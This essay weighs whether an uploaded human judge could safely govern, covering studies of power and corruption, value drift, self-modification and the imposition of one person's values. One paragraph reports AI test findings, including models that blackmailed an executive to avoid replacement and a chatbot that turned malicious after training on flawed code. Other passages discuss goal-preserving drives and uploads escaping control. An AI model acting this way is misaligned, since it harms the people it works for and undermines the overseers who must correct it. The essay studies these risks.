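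In a second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader ought to do. Only 3% chose the option that took money from the followers. The researchers announced this result, appointed 168 leaders and had each make fifteen decisions. Partway through, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and later the fourth option as well. Among leaders who had originally rejected taking the money, 47% of those with low power never took it after that point, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would take the money in all five rounds of a stage rose gradually, from 20% to 25% to 39%, while for low-power leaders it stayed near 14%.

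The researchers had also given everyone a personality test. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This matters for the judge because good character predicted good conduct at low power but did not predict who would change.

Bendahan and colleagues explain their expectation with a simple model, which also shows how a spotless record could mislead. Let x be how much a leader takes, n the most that people consider acceptable, and p her power. Her satisfaction is

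U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

where L is what she starts with, l is her gain from each extra unit, and c(p) is the guilt she feels for each unit beyond n. She stays within the norm as long as c(p) is greater than l. The researchers assume that guilt falls as power rises. Suppose l is 1. A woman whose guilt is 1.2 and a woman whose guilt is 12 both behave perfectly in ordinary life, and nobody can tell them apart from their records. If power halves their guilt, the first drops to 0.6 and starts taking all she can, while the second drops to 6 and never takes a thing.

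The experiment may not have measured corruption, because leaders with more power also had more temptation. The fourth option offered a bigger prize. The basic selfish choice also took only 20 points from each of three followers but all 60 from a single follower, so a leader with three might have thought it less cruel. This affects how strongly the results support the claim that power changes a person, but it hardly matters for predicting an upload's conduct, since a ruler's prizes are enormous and the harm is spread thinly over millions of people.

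In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the one-decision design with 149 leaders and reproduced only part of the original result. The table compares the share of leaders who took money from their followers. The first column of figures gives estimates from a statistical model, and the second gives simple counts.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
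|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with more options were again more selfish, but having more followers made no difference to their choices. Leaders with three followers scored lower on a test of moral reasoning about unrelated dilemmas, though the link between that score and taking money was shaky. The effect of options was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back 14 leaders they had excluded because the sessions were too small to keep anyone anonymous. The researchers suggest that leaders who could identify their followers may have held back.

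Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, studied power that lasts longer and includes punishment. They put people in groups of four for thirty rounds. Each member received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 40 tokens. One randomly chosen member could punish the others throughout, and nobody could punish her. If she forced the others to give everything and gave nothing herself, she got 50 and they got 30. More than 80% of punishers at least once punished someone who had given more than they had themselves. Punishers who could wipe out another player's whole income abused their position more over time than those with milder powers. Letting the group see what each member gave reduced the abuse, but only among punishers with the greater power.

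Other studies have found that power can also make people behave better. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) looked at moral identity, which is how central being a good person is to someone's idea of herself. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Power seemed to make the second group more alert to the moral side of a decision. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes two experiments on cheating with a similar pattern. Power increased cheating among people prompted to think well of it and reduced cheating among people prompted to think badly of it.

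This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty gave no protection. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because honesty as a personality trait differs from moral identity, and feeling powerful differs from having three strangers' money to divide. But nobody knows which result would apply to a judge running a country.

Pooling the studies doesn't settle the matter either. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 comparisons from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found no significant overall effect of temporary power on how much people help, give or cooperate. Many of the studies only evoked a feeling of power, typically by asking people to remember having it, but those that assigned people to powerful roles showed no clear effect either. Powerful people did behave more generously when others could see them. However,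 only 23 of the comparisons specified whether anyone could see, and several entries in the published tables have signs that don't match their confidence intervals, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The studies also measured prosocial behavior, and failing to help people is different from taking money from people who can't resist.

Unlike a living judge, an upload has no glands to set its testosterone, so somebody has to decide what level the emulated brain receives, and keep deciding for as long as it runs. That decision could change how power affects the upload. In the second Swiss experiment, power had more than twice as much effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a related experiment, in which researchers took saliva samples from 206 people and told half of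 them that they would be the boss in a group task.

Together, the experiments make it plausible that power without accountability changes how some people behave, even people who meant to behave well. They do not support a confident prediction about any one person, and the participants were mostly students who held power over small sums for about an hour. Nearly all the experiments measured selfishness, but an upload that imposed its values on everyone might take nothing for itself. Giurge and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people who had recalled being powerful judged other people's wrongdoing with more certainty. For a judge with a strong moral identity, such certainty may be a more realistic danger than greed.

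### What rulers did with power

Some people have held power for decades, and many who held it without limits behaved appallingly, but autocrats are a selected group. Most of them wanted power and got it by defeating others who wanted it, which favours the ruthless. Psychologists have found that dominant people are over-represented in high positions and cheat more in paid tests of honesty, so some of the dishonesty of powerful people may predate their power. The group also excludes rulers who accept limits or retire early, because historians don't count them as autocrats.

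Comparing the same ruler at different times removes some of this bias. When Robert Mugabe took office in Zimbabwe in 1980, he promised reconciliation with his former enemies. Within three years his soldiers had begun a campaign in Matabeleland that killed thousands of civilians. Perhaps power changed him, or perhaps he had only been waiting for the opportunity. Either possibility makes a candidate's earlier conduct a less reliable guide to what they would do with power.

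Hereditary monarchs are a fairer sample in one respect, because they were born into the role. They include tyrants and mild reformers, but nobody has a neutral count of each, and a childhood at court is not an ordinary upbringing.

In a 2005 study, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken measured how much individual rulers matter by examining 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of the change in leadership had nothing to do with politics. Economic growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats but much less after the deaths of democratic leaders. They measured growth, not morality, but the result fits the common-sense view that rulers' personal qualities have more effect when nobody can overrule them.

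The record of autocrats is therefore strong evidence against giving unlimited power to whoever fights hardest for it, but weaker evidence against giving it to the judge, who never sought the office. She would still share one of an autocrat's motives for clinging to power, because she might be deleted if she were deposed, much as deposed dictators often face prison or death.

### Values outside the conditions that formed them

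An upload that resisted every temptation could still govern badly if its values failed in unfamiliar conditions. In his 2018 essay *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, notes that machine-learning systems often perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data. He sees no reason to expect human values to be immune to this problem. People's moral reactions developed in a narrow range of situations. If someone suddenly gained great power or entered an entirely new environment, her values might no longer apply, or might produce nearly random judgments. Dai also worries about new options that some part of human motivation can't resist, like addictive games but stronger, and about moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

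The judge, for example, believes in one person, one vote. Shortly before an election, a rich candidate pays for ten thousand copies of himself. Letting each copy vote would allow him to buy the result, but barring them all would disenfranchise thousands of people who think and feel as he does. The judge's sense of fairness developed in a world where nobody could do this, and it doesn't contain an answer. She will probably reach one anyway, and it may feel as obvious to her as any ruling she ever gave.

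People have coped with new conditions before, including cities of millions, reliable contraception and the internet, by reasoning from old principles. An upload could do the same. But those changes took decades or centuries, different countries tried different answers, and people who disliked the results could argue against them and reverse them. A single upload that decided quickly for everyone would have much less help in noticing its mistakes.

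Dai's comparison with machine learning is a conjecture, since nobody has measured how unfamiliar conditions must become before human values fail. It also applies beyond uploads, because a living president with a sufficiently powerful AI assistant would face the same problem. The argument therefore counts against giving anybody that much power that quickly.

### Compared with an engineered AI

A government that rejected the judge's upload for these reasons might install a de novo AI instead, and that could be worse. AISafety.info cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that emulations are probably safer, though unlikely to arrive in time. People who agree with him think human minds are better understood than de novo AI. A corrupt or bewildered judge would probably go wrong in familiar ways, through vanity, favouritism or paranoia.

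Sceptics reply that developers will know a de novo AI much better than anyone could know an upload. Developers choose its design and training, can study its internal states, and will have tested it far more by the time emulation is possible. Designing an AI to think predictably may also be easier than getting predictability from a copied brain. And the sceptics doubt that humans are especially trustworthy.

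Engineers could inspect an emulation's internals much as they can a language model's, because both are software. They could record every simulated neuron, pause the program and run the same moment again. They would have trouble understanding what they recorded, because a human brain has something like 170 trillion synapses and neuroscientists can't yet read a person's values from them. Researchers who study language models have made more progress. They can identify some of the concepts a model is using and change its behaviour by strengthening or suppressing them, but they still can't reliably predict from the internals what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

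AI systems sometimes behave badly when researchers test them in unfamiliar situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play a video game in which the goal, a coin, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran skilfully past it to the end. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In the same year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional firm. Many blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, some of them in most trials. The testers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and newer models may behave differently. Nobody has tested an upload in a similar way, so its apparent advantage rests on what people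 know about biological humans.

The advantage would also shrink if developers altered the upload to make it more capable. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports a suggestion by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that there might be an "uncanny valley" of powerful emulations that aren't quite human. Developers might find that giving up part of an upload's humanity made it better at something. People's understanding of humans would then be a poor guide to the result, and its makers would lack the compensating benefit of having designed it.

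The comparison between the emulated judge and a de novo AI therefore depends on the job. The judge would probably be more predictable than any existing de novo AI if she worked in a simulated courtroom at natural speed, with human colleagues and a higher court. If she ran the whole government, she would be far outside the conditions in which anyone had known her, and a de novo AI that its developers had tested for years in a similar role might be safer.

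## How values could change over time

An emulated judge who governed well in her first year might care about different things by her two-hundredth. Value drift is a change in what an agent cares about that its earlier self would not endorse. The definition refers to the earlier self in order to exclude learning, changes of opinion and moral improvement.

### Drift, learning and moral growth

Suppose that when engineers first start the judge's upload, she believes courts should always sit in public. After forty calendar years, which are two hundred years for her if she runs at five times natural speed, she rejects that principle and closes the courts to the public.

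She might have learned that gangs were attending hearings to identify witnesses and kill them. In that case, she still wants fair trials and has only changed her opinion about how to get them. Or she might have listened to thousands of defendants describe what publicity did to their families, and come to care about their privacy, which she had hardly considered before. Her values have then changed, but this looks like moral growth, because her earlier self would probably have changed in the same way after hearing the same testimony. Or she might have grown tired of criticism and found that closed courts attract less of it. This change is drift, and her earlier self would be appalled by it.

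The public sees the same locked door in every case. The judge may also be wrong about her own reasons, and may sincerely say she is protecting witnesses when she mostly wants to avoid criticism.

Engineers could save a copy of an upload on the day of the scan, start it up two centuries later and ask what it thinks of the closed courts. This would catch obvious cases of values going wrong, but the copy's answer would depend on how much it learned first. After an afternoon's briefing, it might reject a change that it would have accepted with more experience. If it lived through the two centuries, it might go wrong in the same way and then approve. The later self, with two hundred years' practice in argument, might also be able to persuade the copy to approve almost any change.

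If the judge changes gradually, she might endorse every change from one year to the next, even though her first self would reject the person she finally became. Whether the engineers conclude that she has drifted would then depend on which earlier self they ask.

### Long experience

Psychologists who have followed adults for decades usually report how well people keep their places relative to one another. If they measure how religious people are at thirty and again at fifty, a correlation of 1 means that everyone stayed as far above or below average as before, and a correlation of 0 means that the first scores don't help predict the second.

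The American psychologist E. Lowell Kelly questioned engaged couples about their values in the 1930s and again twenty years later. For religious values, the correlation was 0.75 over one year and 0.60 over twenty. Schimmack (2021), in *Personality Over Time*, explains why the first figure must mostly reflect noise in the questionnaire. If people really changed enough in a year to bring the correlation down to 0.75, almost nothing would be left after twenty. He therefore treats each figure as the questionnaire's reliability, R, multiplied by the true yearly stability, s, once for each year that passes:

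0.75 = R × s

0.60 = R × s²⁰

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s¹⁹ = 0.8, so s is about 0.988. The yearly figure ranged from 0.96 for social values to 0.99 for religious ones across the six kinds of value Kelly measured.

A much newer study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and gave similar results. The average correlation was 0.53 over the first year and 0.44 over all twelve. Schimmack's method gives a yearly stability of about 0.98 from those figures.

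Correlations of this kind miss any change that everyone shares, so researchers also track averages. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one that followed peace activists for 18 years and one that followed the general population for 26. Values kept changing up to about age 40. People came to care more about helping others and about tradition and security, and less about success and power. In the Dutch panel, too, the youngest generation changed most, and the oldest generation's average values did not change.

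The judge, whose brain the engineers scanned after she died in old age, would be long past the age when values change fastest. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* gives another reason to expect her values to stay stable. It reports that values people consider highly important are much more stable than those they consider less important, and fairness is presumably among the judge's most important values. But averages are a poor guide to any one person. When Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 and 2020, the average correlation was 0.61. For a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and for a few the ranking had almost reversed, though careless answers may explain some of that.

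#### A century of small changes

Very small yearly changes could still add up over an upload's life. Suppose values correlate 0.99 from one year to the next. If change accumulates freely, with nothing pulling people back, the correlation after t years is 0.99 multiplied by itself t times:

r(t) = 0.99ᵗ

After 100 years this is about 0.37. People's original values would then account for only about 13% of the differences between them (0.37 squared).

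People may instead have a set point, to which they return after each disturbance. Let c be the share of the differences between people that comes from causes that never change, and a the yearly stability of the rest. The correlation is then

r(t) = c + (1 − c) × aᵗ

and it never falls below c. The table compares free drift with two versions of the set-point model, with a chosen so that all three start at 0.99.

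| Years | Free drift | Half fixed (c = 0.5) | Mostly fixed (c = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The figure of 0.83 comes from *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016), which pooled long-running studies and attributed 83% of the reliable differences in personality traits to stable influences. This estimate is for traits like extraversion, and values might behave differently.

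After twenty years, free drift and the half-fixed model differ by only about 0.01, which is far too little for an ordinary survey to detect. After a century they differ by 0.2. Fraley and Roberts (2005) make the same point in *Patterns of Continuity*. They draw two curves through real personality data, one that falls to zero and another that levels off at about 0.55. A single correlation can't show which curve is right. Researchers need to measure the same people many times, over short and very long intervals, and see whether the correlations keep falling.

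Measuring the same people three times allows a rough test of whether they drift freely. If they do, the correlation between the first and third measurements should equal the product of the correlations over the two shorter intervals. Schimmack tries this on a study that followed students from the start of college to age 40. The correlation was 0.68 during college and 0.62 afterwards, so free drift would give 0.42 over the whole period. The actual correlation was 0.55, which suggests that something limited how far the students drifted.

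An earlier post by Schimmack, *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), gives less support for a strong set point, using data from Americans surveyed three times over twenty years. If Anusic and Schimmack's estimate of the fixed share were right, people should settle near their set points quickly, and the twenty-year correlations should be as high as the ten-year ones. They were a little lower, so the fixed share is probably smaller than the pooled studies suggested. Schimmack also warns that three measurements aren't enough to be sure, because random error in the questionnaire produces much the same pattern as a set point.

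Few studies are long enough to help. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced Scots whose teachers had rated their characters around 1950. Simple comparisons showed no significant stability over 63 years, though a more complex analysis found some stability in how steady people's moods were. Only 174 of the original 1,208 people took part in the follow-up. The later ratings came from the participants and people close to them, who may have used the scale differently from a teacher. Adolescents also change faster than adults, so the study may be a poor guide to how the upload of someone who died in old age would change.

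Even if there is clear evidence that humans have a set point, it might not apply to the judge's upload, which may lack whatever maintains the set point in humans. Fraley and Roberts consider two candidates. One is a constant influence, such as a person's genes or an unchanging environment. The other is people's habit of choosing and shaping their surroundings to suit themselves, as when a sociable person seeks out sociable friends. Genes affect the upload only where engineers have modelled their effects, and it has lost most of its old surroundings. But a ruler can choose her surroundings more freely than most people. If she appoints people who think as she does, they may keep both her good and bad values steady.

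Uploading an older person might not keep the upload's values stable. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 studies and found that the correlation between people's trait scores measured about seven years apart rises from 0.31 in childhood to 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. Older people may be more stable because they have formed firm habits, which an upload would keep, or because they have the same spouse, job and house, which an upload would lose.

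### Self-modification

An upload could also change because someone edits it or because it edits itself. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that uploads will modify themselves to become more intelligent. It warns that such an upload would be very powerful and disconnected from humanity, but its author would probably accept that risk because of the danger from other AI.

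Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent would protect its values while modifying itself. Suppose the judge is considering an edit that would double her speed of thought but make her indifferent to poor defendants. She foresees that she would then treat poor defendants badly. By her current values that would be terrible, so she refuses. The same reasoning works for almost any goal, good or bad, because an agent that changes its goal usually makes the original goal less likely to be achieved.

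The argument assumes that the agent has coherent goals to protect. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also argue that agents who break certain axioms of rational choice are open to exploitation, so an efficient agent would edit itself to obey them. Suppose the judge prefers policy A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could charge her a small fee to switch from C to B, then from B to A, then from A back to C, and repeat this forever. To stop this, she has to reverse one of the three preferences, and her present values don't tell her which. Becoming more rational would then require her to change some of the values she is supposed to be protecting.

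Even an agent that wants to keep its goals may be unable to. Software whose goal is written in one place can copy that part unchanged into its next version, but nobody knows of any such place in a brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research suggesting that people are often unaware of their own values, so an uploaded judge couldn't write a complete list of hers to check herself against after an edit. An edit meant to improve her concentration might act on the same dopamine signals that turn some Parkinson's patients into gamblers. She would then have to use her edited mind to decide whether her values had survived.

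#### Evolutionary search

Engineers might also improve an upload without understanding how it works. They would make many copies, change each one slightly at random, set them all difficult problems, keep the copy that did best and start again from that one. Evolution produced human intelligence in roughly this way over millions of years, but a generation of uploads could take only as long as the engineers needed to test the copies.

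The tests measure ability, so they would not detect a change in values that leaves ability intact. Koenigs and colleagues tested the moral judgements of six patients with brain damage. One of them had an IQ of 143, so a process that selected for intelligence would not have excluded him.

Drift can also build up in one direction without anyone wanting it. Suppose that among a hundred altered copies of an upload, those that solve problems faster tend to be slightly less cautious, with a correlation of −0.2. The fastest copy will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in speed and so, on average, 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations below average in caution. If each generation were copied from the fastest member of the last, the upload would lose about five standard deviations of caution over ten generations, measured by the spread within one generation.

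The hope is that an upload would become clever enough to improve itself safely before its values had drifted far. Longer generations would make this more likely, because each improved upload would have time to study the search and redesign it to cause less drift. Another option is to stop early, while uploads are only a little cleverer than humans and still close to them in values, and have them work on designing a safe de novo AI. Either plan fails if a rival skips the pauses, so everyone able to run such a search would have to cooperate.

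The search may also be easier to supervise than it seems. Engineers would have to give each altered copy time to attempt hard problems, and unaltered uploads running at the same speed could watch the copy throughout.

The search might not work at all. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of uploads, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would get far by altering brains, since random changes to something so complicated almost always make it worse. Some people keep their abilities after large brain injuries, which is some evidence that brains are less fragile than he suggests. But it is much easier for a brain to tolerate damage than to improve, and a brain that keeps working after many random changes could also have many unnoticed changes to its values.

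The harm from a small drift in values would depend on its form. If the upload came to care slightly more about prosperity and slightly less about privacy, it might still provide plenty of both, especially if it were very capable. If it stopped caring about privacy altogether, greater capability would only let it disregard people's privacy more thoroughly. The worst case may be an upload that keeps a human appetite for power or cruelty but loses compassion, because it would still be interested in people and could seek to dominate or hurt them.

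The first people to be uploaded would probably not be typical. Early scans will destroy the brain and may fail, so living volunteers will tend to be unusually willing to take risks. An evolutionary search would create many psychologically damaged copies, so only people who could accept doing that to versions of themselves would agree to it. Both factors select for people who are less likely to worry about value drift. Interest in uploading currently overlaps with concern about AI safety, which makes volunteers more likely to worry about drift, though this effect is perhaps weaker.

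The first filter does not affect the judge, because she is scanned after her death and gives up nothing by agreeing. She might not pass the second, because the conscience that made people trust her could well lead her to refuse. A government determined to have a cleverer upload would then look for somebody with fewer scruples.

### Selection among many uploads

A society's prevailing values can change even if no individual's do. Hanson imagines employers repeatedly copying their most productive workers, until most uploads descend from a few people. In his scenario, competition drives wages down towards the cost of running a copy, and the remaining uploads work most of their waking hours. An upload who wants long holidays or refuses certain jobs on principle may keep her values but be copied less often, so those values become less common.

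Even a small advantage in copying can eventually make one group's values dominant. Suppose that half of all uploads are conscientious objectors to some kind of work, and that each round of copying increases the number of others by 2% relative to the objectors. After 200 rounds, the others outnumber the objectors by about 52 to 1 and make up 98% of the population.

Bostrom worried in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that such competition could eliminate the humour, music, games and conversation that people spend so much time on. These activities may have survived partly because they helped our ancestors to impress mates and allies. In an economy of uploads, they might no longer bring enough advantage to justify the time they take. Bostrom also imagined uploads replacing parts of their own minds with standard modules that did the same work better, until the economy was highly productive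 but nobody in it was conscious.

Selection could also favour good qualities. Employers would pay for honesty and patience, and Hanson expects uploads to remain recognisably human, at least for the period he tries to predict. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that selection would favour copies willing to sacrifice themselves for their group, which could be admirable or alarming depending on the group's goals.

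A government that ran only one judge would avoid this kind of competition, but it could still choose which version of her continues. Suppose officials save a copy of her every month and, after any serious quarrel, restart her from whichever saved copy was easiest to work with. Although nobody has edited her values and each restart may seem reasonable, after a hundred restarts the officials may have a judge who rarely objects to anything.

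### What preventing change would cost

Officials could prevent most drift by restoring an uploaded judge from her original scan every morning. This would keep her from growing tired of criticism or gradually becoming more compliant, but it would also keep her from discovering that she had been wrong about anything important. Until 1991, English courts generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Many judges considered fair at the time accepted this rule, and an upload of one of them, restored every morning to the views of 1950, would still be enforcing it.

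Finding that a person's values have drifted doesn't settle whether they changed for the worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to do so, even if he later begs her. Most readers want her to keep the promise, but most also share the young man's ideals. If he had instead defended serfdom and feared that age would make him merciful, they would hope she broke the promise.

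So far, societies have been able to change their values even when old people kept theirs. Leijen and colleagues found clear differences between generations but little change among the oldest people, which suggests that a society's values shift partly because younger people replace older ones. An upload that stays in office is not replaced, so the more stable the judge's values turn out to be, the longer people born after her scan will live under the convictions she held when she was scanned.

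## One person's values and everyone else's

Even if an emulated judge's values survived the copying and never drifted, they would still be only her own. People hopeful about emulation often overlook this. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, calls software made by emulation "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The institute's page for its next meeting, *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), describes emulation similarly.

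In AI safety, a system is aligned if it reliably pursues what some person or group wants. An upload reliably pursues what she herself wants, which is good for other people only if she wants the right things. The 2023 report is more cautious in its closing notes. It calls uploads "potentially easier to align" than other advanced AI, which implies that they would still need to be aligned.

### Desires, care and authority

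The claim that an upload is aligned because it is human conflates three things: having human desires, caring about what other people desire, and having the authority to decide for them. A burglar has human desires, and they lead him to steal. Most parents care what their children want, sometimes more than they care about themselves. But a neighbour who loved those children just as much, and would bring them up better, would still have no right to take them from their parents.

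A faithful upload would have human desires, and Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that this means it would not be aligned with anyone else. Stalin had human desires too, and people would never have needed locks or police if sharing the same kinds of desire made them safe for one another. Caring about someone else's desires as one's own is unusual enough to have its own name, love. Dearnaley grants that all but a few per cent of people have a working conscience, so most uploads would be less dangerous than an AI indifferent to people. But he thinks a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest and would want to survive only to go on helping, a standard that even very good parents don't meet.

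Nobody asks a surgeon or a prime minister to be selfless, because other people can stop them. It is more reasonable to ask it of a ruler whom nobody can stop, which is the case Dearnaley has in mind. But engineers could make an uploaded judge selfless only by removing her concern for herself and her family. The result would be a different person, and the judge's thirty years of fair rulings would be much weaker evidence of how that person would behave.

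Dearnaley adds that uploads would not be aligned with each other, since they would each want things for themselves and their own relatives. If one upload's intelligence grew faster than the rest through enhancement, the others would be at that upload's mercy, along with everyone who still had a body. Dearnaley therefore considers uploading more dangerous than AI, and thinks only an aligned AI could keep uploads under control. His argument depends heavily on uploads being able to enhance themselves a great deal, which Hanson doubts.

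However, one writer who thinks emulation research does more harm than good accepts that a finished upload would be aligned, or mostly aligned, in a sense, compared with a de novo AI that might kill everyone. An upload with ordinary human attachments would have strong reasons to prevent human extinction, and might be clever enough to succeed. This is a fair point about extinction, but it doesn't show that the upload would run the schools as parents want.

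*Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes the more careful claim that an upload would be aligned with its own original. A typical upload would care at least a little about its original, and if it came to control the world, it would keep her safe and improve her life. For some people, the match could be nearly perfect if the upload kept studying its original as the two grew apart. But the essay rejects the idea of "human values" in general and seeks only to align one system with one person. This offers nothing to the other eight billion people, and in the judge's case it helps no one, because her original is dead.

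An upload who cared about everybody could still govern in ways that people would hate. She might calculate that the money spent heating one pensioner's flat could make ten thousand digital people happy, and switch off the heating. Her concern would be sincere, but the pensioner never agreed to let her weigh his comfort against theirs. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a popular image of the future in which a powerful AI that loves humanity rules as a benevolent dictator. The upload could fill that position, but her love for people would not give her a right to it.

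### What counts as imposition

The judge imposes her values on a man when all of the following are true:

1. She settles some part of how he lives.
2. She settles it by her values and not by his.
3. He has not consented.
4. He can neither refuse nor get the decision reversed.

If an uploaded person publishes an essay on modesty and millions of people start dressing plainly, she has influenced them rather than imposed her values, because anyone can ignore her. If she gives a man reasons and he changes his mind after weighing them, she has persuaded him. She leads people when they have agreed to follow her decisions and can stop. Lawful coercion is the closest to imposition, because a taxpayer can't refuse to pay. But he can go to court or help vote the government out, and the next government can repeal the tax.

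The losing side must have a real chance to reverse a decision. A religious minority that loses every vote and has no court to protect it has no such chance, and an elected majority can impose its values on that minority as thoroughly as a dictator could.

The definition gets harder to apply when the judge means well. Suppose she comes to believe that eating meat is wrong and bans it, although most people want to go on eating it. If a parliament can repeal the ban or replace her, the ban is unpopular but lawful coercion, much like a court striking down a popular law. If nobody can, it is imposition, even if she is right about animals. Some impositions may still be justified. A ruler who freed slaves against the wishes of most free citizens would be imposing on the slaveholders, who were already imposing far more on the slaves. Calling an act an imposition means only that it needs a justification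 stronger than the ruler's own conviction.

Now suppose she bans nothing and instead persuades everyone to give up meat, with arguments better than any human could devise. Their consent means little if they could not have withheld it. One test is whether she could have persuaded the same people of the opposite. If she could, their agreement depends on what she wanted them to think and not on the merits, and she has imposed her view as surely as if she had banned meat. If her skill works only for conclusions that the evidence supports, she is more like a very good teacher. People might find out which is true by asking an equally skilled opponent to argue the other side and waiting a year before acting. Dearnaley expects superhuman persuasion to turn out badly even if the person using it meant to use it only for good.

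In a third case, she learns that a terrorist will release an engineered virus in six hours, and she seals off a city without asking anyone. But nearly all the residents want to live, so she is acting on their values as well as her own, much as a doctor does when treating an unconscious patient. The resemblance weakens if the quarantine becomes permanent, or if she is trying to prevent something that only she considers a catastrophe, such as a decline in religious belief.

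Some people want uploads so that a trusted team of them, running fast, could stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Most people would probably endorse the aim of staying alive, but stopping all such projects could require watching every large computer in the world for decades. People disagree sharply about how much surveillance a given risk justifies, and the team would have to decide that for everyone.

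The judge might try to avoid this by enforcing only rules that let people live differently. She would forbid violence, guarantee everyone the right to leave their community, and otherwise not interfere. In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stresses that people's own values include pluralism and tolerance towards values unlike theirs, so a ruler can hold firm values and still leave others a lot of freedom. But a sect that believes its children will be damned if they leave does not see a right to leave as neutral, and if the sect can never change the rule, the judge has imposed her values on it. This is a much smaller imposition than choosing the sect's religion, so it makes sense to treat imposition as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how much of life a ruler decides, for how many people and for how long.

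People can also lose control of their society's values without anyone imposing on them. LessWrong's page on whole brain emulation suggests that the values of the most-copied uploads could come to dominate. If that happened, it would result from many employers each hiring copies, and no single person would have chosen it. Someone who disliked the result would be just as stuck as under a dictator, but removing one person from power would not change it.

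### How far people disagree

It would matter less which person was chosen if everyone had nearly the same values, and to some extent people do. In 2011 the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared surveys of people's values from dozens of countries and found more agreement than disagreement about which values matter most. Values differed much more among people in the same country than between the averages for different countries, so choosing a ruler from the right culture would do little to solve the problem.

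Questions about specific conduct divide people more. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 40,000 people in 40 countries which of several practices were morally unacceptable. The median share across countries was 78% for extramarital affairs, 56% for abortion, 42% for drinking alcohol and 14% for contraception. For homosexuality, the share ranged from 6% in Spain to 98% in Ghana. Many people who disapprove of drinking would still leave drinkers alone, so these answers don't measure support for bans. But a ruler has to decide whether the law allows or bans each practice.

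People who agree on the same principles can still disagree about how much weight to give each. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, millions of volunteers chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Volunteers almost everywhere preferred to save more lives over fewer and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in some parts of the world. The volunteers were mostly young men with internet access, so the differences between whole populations could be larger or smaller than the experiment found. A government that allocates hospital beds has to choose one weighting, and if the judge were in charge, it would be hers.

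Moderate disagreement on single questions adds up quickly. If 70% of people agree with a judge on each of ten questions, and their answers to different questions are unrelated, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, agree with her on all ten. Real opinions cluster, so the actual share would be higher, but even a judge with average opinions would overrule almost everyone on at least one question.

Some people also want to control what others do, and regard this as a moral duty. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes ancestors who gave up the freedom they already had to worship as they pleased, and left to found communities where nobody could disagree. They may have been kind and honest in their private lives, and a test for cruelty or greed would not have excluded them.

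Small differences in values could grow very large under a ruler with enough power, an idea Carlsmith examines in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). People's moral views are similar partly because everyone formed them on the same familiar cases, such as theft and charity. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. Both will give money to a hospital. If each had unlimited power, the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with blissful minds, and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty, since then nobody would suffer.

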